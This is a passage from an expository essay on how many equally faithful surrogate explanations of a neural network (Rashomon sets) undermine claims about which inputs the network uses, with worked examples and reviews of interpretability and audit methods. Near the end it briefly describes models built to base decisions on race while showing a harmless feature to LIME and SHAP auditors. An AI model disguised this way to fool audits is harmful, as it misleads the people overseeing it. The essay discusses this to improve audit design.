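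| Penalty per leaf | Score of the two-leaf tree | Score of the eight-leaf tree | What all good trees have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | they use all three inputs |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | they use only $x_3$ |

Intermediate-size trees fall outside the tolerance in both rows. Doubling the penalty replaces one unanimous conclusion with its opposite, even though the teacher, queries and tolerance stay the same.

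Surrogates can also appear to agree because of how an analyst measures agreement. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines six common scores that compare an explanation with a linear model's true weights, using only their signs and order. An explanation that ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, with both positive, gets the same scores whether the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. If all good surrogates rank $x_1$ first, that ranking may be right, but the surrogates could still differ widely on how much $x_2$ matters.

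### What linear surrogates missed in *Faithful to What?*

Eshbaugh measured a case in which the surrogate class leaves something out. For each data set, he compared a linear regression fitted to the real outcomes, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. He measured fidelity by $R^2$, which he calls the linearity score when the surrogate is linear.

On medical insurance costs, the network explained 87% of the variation in real costs and the direct linear regression 78%. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67%. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage lay in the part of its behaviour that the surrogate didn't capture. As a check, he also used the curve $x\sin x$ plus noise, which a straight line can't follow. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 there, and the surrogate's fidelity was about −0.01, which made its failure obvious,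 whereas the 0.92 on the insurance data gave hardly any warning.

The 67% probably has a second cause. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same records, the surrogate's squared error equals that of the direct fit plus the part of the network's own error that is linear in the inputs. As shares of the variation in costs, that is 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11. The network's total error is 0.13, so most of it would have to be a linear mistake, such as predictions that are consistently too low. A well-trained network would not normally make such a mistake. If this network did, a surrogate that copied the mistake was being faithful to the network.

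The 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed matters more for consensus. Eshbaugh fitted one surrogate per network, but every near-optimal linear surrogate would have missed the same 8%, because no linear model can represent it. Agreement among them would therefore have given no information about what the network had learned beyond a linear fit.

### Does the tolerance admit the right surrogate?

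In the tree example with a penalty of 0.2, the second premise holds because the class contains a perfect copy of the teacher. The third fails because the tolerance excludes that copy, whose score is 0.2 above the best.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, tested for this failure in a set-up close to distillation. They split each of four data sets in two, fitted a different small tree to each half, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They then drew between 100 and 500,000 records, hid which half each came from, and checked whether a Rashomon set contained both trees. At every sample size, the uncorrected sets left out trees they should have contained. More records didn't fix this, because the program that listed the trees had to add a penalty for each leaf, which the loss limit didn't include. At 0.01 per leaf, for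 example, a perfect tree with two leaves has a penalised loss of 0.02.

Their remedy is to raise the limit by the largest possible penalty plus a margin for sampling error,

$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}},$$

for a loss between 0 and 1, where $C$ is at least the number of models in the set and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With a million trees, 10,000 records and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is 2.8 percentage points. A hundred times as many queries would cut it to 0.28. The penalty for eight leaves adds eight points, whatever the number of queries.

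The usual advice on tolerances doesn't address the third premise. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions choosing an increase in risk that is acceptable in practice, or asking which models can be told apart using the data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls the choice application dependent. A tolerance can be sensible on all these grounds and still exclude the one surrogate that relies on income as the network does. *Partial Order in Chaos* notes that a low enough limit on the loss leaves the set empty, and then every statement about all its members is trivially true, including contradictory ones.

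### Which inputs does the claim cover?

Suppose the analyst queries the teacher $3x_3+x_1x_2$ only on cases where $x_2=1$. On these cases the teacher equals $3x_3+x_1$, which a linear surrogate matches exactly, and every surrogate within 0.01 of the best gives $x_1$ a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. In all of these surrogates, raising $x_1$ raises the output. The same is true of the teacher when $x_2=1$, but when $x_2=-1$, raising $x_1$ lowers the teacher's output.

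Fidelity can also fall sharply outside the sampled range. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The surrogate's typical error in predicting real prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. An analyst could not have detected this reversal from fidelity, which was about the same in both groups.

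### "Not shown to be used" and "shown not to be used"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network ignores an input because some good surrogates do. In the earlier example with correlated inputs, the teacher is $x_1+x_2$ and its reliance on $x_1$ is 2, while reliance among surrogates within a tolerance of 0.02 ranges from 0 to 7.96. All four premises hold, since the class contains the teacher, and the inference correctly places the teacher's reliance inside the range. But because the range includes zero, it doesn't show that the network uses $x_1$.

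It doesn't show that the network ignores $x_1$ either. If the teacher were $2x_2$, which does ignore $x_1$, the range at the same tolerance would run from about 0 to 1.98, so both teachers give ranges that start at zero. To show that a network doesn't use an input, an analyst needs the *upper* end of the range to be near zero and the four premises to hold. For the linear surrogates of $3x_3+x_1x_2$, the upper end was near zero but the premises didn't all hold.

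Donnelly and colleagues come close to confusing the two claims. In their loan repayment data, every near-optimal tree needs a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassifies 29% of applicants. If the analyst admits trees that misclassify up to 32%, to allow for a useful input that nobody recorded, the range of the score's importance reaches zero. They conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score, but they don't identify one that could. The range shows only that the data don't rule out a replacement.

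Leaving inputs out of the surrogate can create the reverse illusion, in which all good surrogates use an input the network ignores. Suppose the network computes $2x_2$, but the analyst's table contains only a correlated input, $x_1$. The best surrogate, $1.98x_1$, has 98% fidelity, and every surrogate within 0.02 of it relies heavily on $x_1$.

### Widening the class or the tolerance

An analyst who doubts the second or third premise can admit more surrogates. Fisher and colleagues allow a class to mix several kinds, such as all linear models together with all small trees, and point out that a more flexible class gives wider and more cautious bounds. *Can we Agree?* (2023) passes on similar advice, to look for consensus among models with different assumptions or biases. What widening achieves depends on whether the loss limit moves with the new best surrogate:

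| Teacher | Surrogates admitted | Range of reliance on $x_1$ | Teacher's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_3+x_1x_2$ | linear, within 0.01 of the best | exactly 0 | 2 |
| $3x_3+x_1x_2$ | linear plus a term in $x_1x_2$, within 0.01 of the new best | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 |
| $3x_3+x_1x_2$ | linear plus a term in $x_1x_2$, loss up to the old limit of 1.01 | about 0 to 4 | 2 |
| $x_1+x_2$, correlated | linear, within 0.02 | 0 to 7.96 | 2 |
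| $2x_2$, correlated | linear, within 0.02 | about 0 to 1.98 | 0 |
| $2x_2$, correlated | $x_1$ only, within 0.02 | 7.3 to 8.4 | 0 |

Adding the right term makes the conclusion in the second row correct, but only an analyst who already suspects an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would add it. The more cautious approach in the third row gives a range that contains the true value, but that range is also compatible with a network that ignores $x_1$ and with one that relies on it twice as much as this one does.

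A wide tolerance also fills the set with poor surrogates. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* proves that on large data sets, when the tolerance is fairly small, the average member has almost the maximum error allowed. Similarly, if every weight vector in a set of linear surrogates counts equally, the average member uses $p/(p+2)$ of the tolerance, where $p$ is the number of weights. That is half for two weights and 91% for twenty, so an average or a majority vote mostly reflects surrogates near the error limit.

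### What consensus is good for

There is still a good case for consensus. A single surrogate depends on a penalty, a search order or a random seed, and a claim that only some members support may result from one of these. For this reason, Fisher and colleagues expect the range to be less affected by an individual analyst's choices. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes many explanations of a data set from differently worded prompts, with a random fifth of the inputs hidden each time. The system splits the explanations into separate claims and keeps those supported by more than half of the explanations. Li argues that a claim which recurs across independent, near-optimal explanations is far more likely to be genuine than one produced by a single prompt.

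The strength of this argument depends on how independent the explanations are. If each of eleven explanations had a 30% chance of being wrong about a claim, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. If they always erred together, the majority would be wrong 30% of the time. Surrogates from one class, fitted with one loss on one distribution, share many sources of error. Li's proofs avoid this problem by assuming that a badly unfaithful explanation can't lead to a near-optimal model. The surrogate $3x_3$ violates that assumption, because it is the best linear model of its teacher but misses two of the three inputs.

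Consensus removes claims that depend on which good surrogate the program happened to return, but the claims that remain still depend on the surrogate class, penalty, tolerance and queries the analyst chose. A report can make this clear by stating the finding accurately as "no linear surrogate within 0.01 of the best gives $x_1$ a weight above 0.1, and the best one leaves 10% of the network's variation unexplained", rather than falsely claiming that the network ignores $x_1$.

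Disagreement among surrogates supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does, because it doesn't need the second or third premise. If even one surrogate within the tolerance doesn't use postcode, fidelity at that level can't establish that the network uses it, even if every other surrogate in the set does.

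## Can further evidence single out one surrogate, and is one needed?

Further evidence can often shrink a Rashomon set, sometimes to a single surrogate within the chosen class, but some surrogates would remain tied after every possible experiment. Whether such a tie matters depends on how the surrogate will be used.

### Querying the teacher on other inputs

In the correlated example, where the teacher is $x_1+x_2$, drawing the two inputs independently leaves the surrogate (1, 1) perfect, while (2, 0) drops from explaining 99.5% of the teacher's variance to explaining none. The analyst can get most of this benefit while still drawing most queries from the original distribution. If one query in ten uses independent draws, the average product of the inputs falls from 0.99 to 0.891. At a tolerance of 0.02, the weight on $x_1$ must then lie between 0.69 and 1.31, instead of between 0 and 2.

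Independent queries do not break every tie. The diagonal teacher's inputs were already independent, and the best split on $x_1$ still ties with the best split on $x_2$. In the example $3x_3+x_1x_2$ the inputs were also independent, and every good linear surrogate still missed $x_1$. Independent queries help when the class contains the right surrogate but correlated inputs make it hard to distinguish from the others.

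The usual objection is that such inputs never occur. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that scrambling one column of a data set can create retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate to make predictions for such cases, so they consider explanations based on those predictions unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data "extrapolation, not interpretation".

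Borgonovo and colleagues propose ways to scramble an input that keep the new cases within the data. One refines the conditional reliance of Fisher and colleagues, which predicts an input from the others and swaps only the prediction errors between cases. The refined method converts each input to a normal scale by rank, swaps the errors on that scale, and converts the results back. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula).

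In the correlated example, the teacher's conditional reliance on $x_1$ is 0.04, compared with 2 when the scrambling is unrestricted. The lower figure correctly measures what $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known, but a reader would take it to mean that $x_1$ hardly matters to a network that gives it half the weight. If the two inputs were perfectly correlated, conditional reliance on $x_1$ would be zero for every network, including one that used only $x_1$.

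In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. They argue that both are legitimate and answer different questions. To calculate an input's contribution, both versions fill in values for the inputs that are still unknown. The interventional version draws these values at random from other cases, even if the resulting combination is impossible. The observational version uses values that are typical given the known inputs.

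The difference is large in the correlated example. Take a case where both inputs equal 1, and suppose they are normally distributed:

| Teacher | Interventional credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Observational credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 and 2 | 0.99 and 1.01 |

The observational version can hardly distinguish a network that uses both inputs from one that ignores $x_1$. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the observational version gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

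They then tested which version is more useful. Using records from a lending site, they trained a model to predict default and let each applicant change up to ten inputs to the average values, in the order the explanation ranked them. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and there the observational ranking found more of the 40. The more useful version therefore depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the model, as a rejected loan applicant does, or about what it predicts, as a biologist studying a disease does.

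A surrogate explains a network, so the applicant's case is the relevant one. "The network relies on income" means that its output would change if income changed and everything else stayed the same. If income and postcode always move together in practice, that is already a claim about inputs that never occur, and someone who refuses to query them has no way to check it. (Someone with no access to the model can't query them at all. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for that situation, can only be true to the data.)

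The objection is also somewhat weaker because the queries don't have to be extreme. In the correlated example, the two inputs typically differ by about 0.14, so a case with $x_1=1.1$ and $x_2=1$ is ordinary. Moving $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the teacher's output by 0.1. The surrogate (2, 0) predicts a rise of 0.2, (0, 2) predicts none and (3, −1) predicts 0.3. If the teacher is noise-free, queries within the range of real cases can therefore distinguish the surrogates, although this works less well for a forest, whose output moves in jumps.

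### Evidence from inside the network

Some rival explanations predict the same output for every input and differ only in the internal steps they describe. Suppose a lending network has two hidden units that switch on for the same applicants, and it approves an applicant if either unit is on. A circuit that keeps only one of these units reproduces every decision, whichever unit it keeps. Both possible circuits therefore pass the usual test, in which researchers disable everything outside the circuit.

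Intervening on the full network rules out both surrogates as complete accounts. Switching off just one unit, whichever it is, for an approved applicant doesn't change the decision, so neither unit decides alone. Switching on either unit for a rejected applicant makes the network approve. Only the rule "either unit is enough" fits all these results. These interventions would not settle whether the network takes the larger of the two activations or adds them and caps the sum at 1, because the two rules differ only at intermediate values such as 0.5 and 0.5.

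*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. It recommends richer questions, mainly targeted interventions, to reduce overdetermination, and a narrower class of admissible explanations to reduce underspecification.

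Méloux and colleagues favour a stricter rule for circuits, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for whatever it omits. In the lending network, a circuit with only the first unit fails this rule because the omitted unit can change the decision. The rule excludes explanations that are only sufficient, but it can't distinguish between two complete explanations that predict the same result for every intervention. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, intervening on activations was also not enough to single out one algorithm.

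The objection about unrealistic inputs also applies to interventions on a network's activations. An intervention can create combinations of activations that no input produces, and so activate a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for a method that locates a variable inside a network. The method's defenders replied in part that its explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour. That reply is reasonable if the aim was prediction and control, but it doesn't show that the network ordinarily uses the pathway.

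Researchers can also run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, to rule out explanations that the method would produce anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in BERT, a language model, with random weights, some internal activity correlated significantly, before any correction for the number of tests, with whether film reviews were positive. However, two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both pass this comparison.

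### Networks with a known mechanism

If researchers build a network themselves, they can check an explanation against how the network is known to work. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs the network as well as the data, because a network trained on data labelled by a known rule may learn a different rule. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) keeps ordinary training but reassigns the labels and adds a feature, such as a watermark, that the model must use to predict them. Even then, more than one explanation can be plausible. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom, a model could recognise the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top, so the paper counts both areas as correct.

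These tests rule out fitting methods, not individual surrogates, and a method that passes on one network may fail on the next. For example, the absolute-value penalty, set to 0.4 on both inputs, gave the right pattern for the teachers $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_1$, so an analyst might trust it. But for the teacher $3x_1-x_2$, with the same correlated inputs, it gives the surrogate (1.81, 0), which explains 98.5% of the variance but does not show that raising $x_2$ lowers the output. For $2x_1$ it gives (1.80, 0), so an analyst could hardly distinguish the two teachers by their surrogates. *AttributionLab* notes that its tests can show a method to be unfaithful, but that testing only on designed networks may give a biased picture.

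### Simplicity and other constraints

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, which supports choosing the simpler of two faithful surrogates. This preference rules out surrogates with unnecessary parts, but it doesn't help choose between the two best splits for the diagonal teacher or between the two loan trees, because the members of each pair are equally simple. For candidates that differ slightly in size, Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one extra node, and they report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

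A constraint can also leave only one surrogate without giving any reason to believe it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) write in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a penalty "may select a model without identifying it from the observations". They want anyone who imposes a restriction to justify it with subject knowledge.

Suppose the developers of the teacher $x_1+x_2$ can show that, by construction, raising either input never lowers the output. An analyst can then use this fact about the network to discard any surrogate with a negative weight. At a tolerance of 0.08, the possible weights on $x_1$ shrink from between −1 and 3 to between 0 and about 2.2. This rules out the surrogate (3, −1) but leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2). Excluding negative weights only because positive ones are easier to read would remove the same surrogates, but it would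 not be based on evidence about the network.

### Tests across a whole Rashomon set

Several papers from 2026 compare explanations across many good models. They explain each model separately, so each model serves as a teacher with its own explanation, not as a surrogate.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* checks explanations without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers who can't say what a program should output can often still say how its output should change when the input changes. The paper trained 85 models of six kinds on house prices and again on wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. That left 16 models of house prices and 27 of wine quality. It explained each model's predictions with two methods, LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), and tested five relations, including these:

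- Changing the input ranked highest should move the prediction more than changing the input ranked lowest. This failed in 6% of cases for house prices, and in 20% (LIME) and 26% (SHAP) for wine.
- Changing an input with almost no credit should have almost no effect. Between 26% and 33% of such inputs had a noticeable effect on the prediction or the explanation.
- If the explanations of two models name different top inputs, each model should respond more strongly to the input named for it. For SHAP, this failed in 76% of such pairs for house prices and 66% for wine.

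The last result suggests that disagreement between explanations of good models often comes from the explanation method. If the two comparisons in each pair were coin tosses, the relation would fail 75% of the time, and the paper reports results near those of random explanations. However, the top inputs differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP, and in even fewer with LIME. On the wine data, LIME almost always named the same top input for all 27 models. The experiments don't show whether that input really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models. The paper tested only 50 inputs per data set, and its changes to the inputs may have created unrealistic cases.

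Passing such a test shows that an explanation fits its own model, which is not enough to choose between surrogates. The surrogates (2, 0) and (0, 2) both pass the third relation, since each responds more to the input it weights more heavily. Comparing them with the teacher in the same experiment shows that both are wrong. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the teacher's output by 1, while (2, 0) predicts a rise of 2 and (0, 2) predicts no change.

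*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* uses only real inputs, because an auditor who relied on unusual queries would be fooled by a disguised model. Slack and colleagues (2019) showed how to build one that bases its decisions on race or gender in realistic cases but on a harmless input, or foil, in the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generate. The explanations then name the foil instead of race or gender.

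The paper's own test, AXE, takes the inputs an explanation ranks as most important and finds the real cases most similar on those inputs. It then checks whether the model's decisions on those cases predict its decision on the case being explained. AXE gave the correct explanation the best score for all ten disguised models. Two older scores, which change inputs and measure how the output changes, failed for three and seven of the ten, respectively.

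AXE has the opposite weakness, since it can barely distinguish inputs that are strongly correlated. Suppose a network approves everyone whose $x_2$ is positive and ignores $x_1$, and the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. Predicting each decision from cases with similar values of $x_1$ is then right about 95% of the time, so an explanation based on $x_1$ scores nearly as well as the correct one. The gap was larger in the experiment, where explanations based on a foil scored 0.68 to 0.77 and correct ones scored at least 0.95. An auditor needs to query the model on real cases to learn how it treats people, and on altered cases to separate the effects of correlated inputs.

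Apicella and colleagues found that near-optimal networks differed in which inputs were important, looking only at cases where the networks gave the same answer. They caution that these differences are evidence about which inputs go with a prediction and do not support causal claims about the networks' internal workings.

### Should there be only one explanation?

On the pragmatic view, an explanation needs to predict what the network does and help people control it, and two explanations can both do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects it to constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's position that a scientific theory must get the observable facts right but need not describe hidden reality. On this position, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's features without claiming that they are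 the network's real concepts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". It defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different models, and proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite idea, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. If so, an explanation can be right or wrong, and they argue that how well it fits a network is well defined. On this view, two incompatible accounts can't both describe how the network works. If a neuron computes "not both" in one account and "neither" in another, a researcher who says the network works in both ways has not explained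 it. But two explanations can still tie on a well-defined measure of fit, so this position doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right one.

Pluralism is convincing when the accounts have different purposes. For example, descriptions of whole attention heads and of single neurons can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the way of simplifying, then looked for accounts that still conflicted, so the pluralist defence doesn't cover their cases.

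The pragmatic standard is also stricter than it sounds, because control requires knowing what happens when someone changes an input, and many members of a Rashomon set give wrong predictions about this. Suppose someone wants to raise the output of the teacher $x_1+x_2$ by 1 by changing only $x_2$. The surrogate (3, −1), which has 98% fidelity, implies that they should lower $x_2$ by 1, but that would lower the output by 1. A pragmatist who insists on control must reject this surrogate for the same reason as someone who wants the truth about the network. The two sides disagree only about accounts that predict the same result for every change anyone could make.

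### The comparison with mechanics

Philosophers call that last situation contrastive underdetermination: two rival theories fit all possible evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. Consider a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from rest. The Lagrangian version works with position and velocity $\dot q$, and takes the difference between kinetic and potential energy,

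$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12 m\dot q^2-\tfrac12 kq^2 .$$

The weight follows the path that makes the total of this quantity over time stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path don't alter it to first order. This gives $m\ddot q=-kq$. The Hamiltonian version works with position and momentum $p$, and takes the total energy,

$$H=\frac{p^2}{2m}+\tfrac12 kq^2,\qquad \dot q=\frac{p}{m},\qquad \dot p=-kq .$$

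Combining the last two equations gives $m\ddot q=-kq$ again. The two versions describe the world in different terms, but no experiment with the spring could support one over the other.

Further queries can break most ties between surrogates. The surrogates (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the existing evidence equally well, but the right query would distinguish them. Similarly, two circuits that both reproduce a behaviour may predict different results when someone switches off a component. We can't inspect the underlying rules of nature, but we have every weight of the teacher, so we can compute what it would output after any given change. The weights are already a complete account of the network, but they are too long for a person to read.

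The comparison does hold for some ties. The two loan trees, one of which splits on income first and the other on defaults, agree on every possible applicant. The two ways of writing $x_1x_2$ as an additive model also agree on every input. If someone asks only about inputs and outputs, the choice within each pair is a choice of notation, and reading the network's weights won't help. Whether income or defaults comes first could still have an answer if the question were about the network's internals, for instance if one layer tested for defaults only after an earlier layer had detected a steady income.

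Some questions about a network's workings are computationally hard to answer even when every weight is known. Méloux and colleagues cite proofs of this and suggest that mechanistic explanations may stay underdetermined as a result. For a large language model, the choice between two equally faithful explanations may remain unresolved indefinitely because nobody can run enough experiments, even if experiments could settle it in principle.

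### When several surrogates are harmless

For *prediction* on familiar inputs, any surrogate in the set is adequate, since two surrogates with 99% fidelity disagree on at most 2% of applicants. Anyone who needs the decision for a particular applicant should still run the network, since that applicant may be among the 2%.

In *debugging*, having several surrogates is an advantage. One tree may suggest that a network misuses postcode and another that it misuses income, and an engineer can test both on the network itself. A false lead wastes one experiment. It would be a mistake to read one surrogate and conclude that there is nothing else to find.

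An *audit* is different because the explanation itself is the evidence. "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion", writes Mahale. In Mahale's study, analysts who chose different defensible settings could have filed conflicting statements about the same circuit task. Agreeing on a standard setting is of limited help, since a regulator could easily standardise the wrong one. The methods used to replace disabled parts and corrupt inputs together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. The evaluation metric accounted for less than 1% of that variation but had the most influence on the statement.

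Mukundan and colleagues propose that when the evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. For the COMPAS score, scrambling race and sex raised the loss of good surrogates by between 0% and 56%. If the assumptions behind that range hold, an auditor could conclude that COMPAS passes a rule requiring the increase to stay below 100%, but could not determine whether it passes a rule forbidding any reliance on race and sex.

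Having several equally faithful surrogates does the most harm when people use one to predict what a model will do in new conditions. Mukundan and colleagues mention case counts in an epidemic, which depend on both the number of infections and the share that doctors detect. Suppose doctors record 1,000 cases. One model could have 10,000 infections with 10% detected, and another 2,000 infections with 50% detected. Both match the records equally well, but if everyone were tested, the first would predict 10,000 cases and the second 2,000.

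An analyst studying a network can often create the new conditions and query the network directly, which makes the surrogates' forecasts unnecessary. If nobody knows yet what the new inputs will look like, the analyst can't do this, and good agreement with the network on the old inputs is no reason to prefer one surrogate's forecast to another's.
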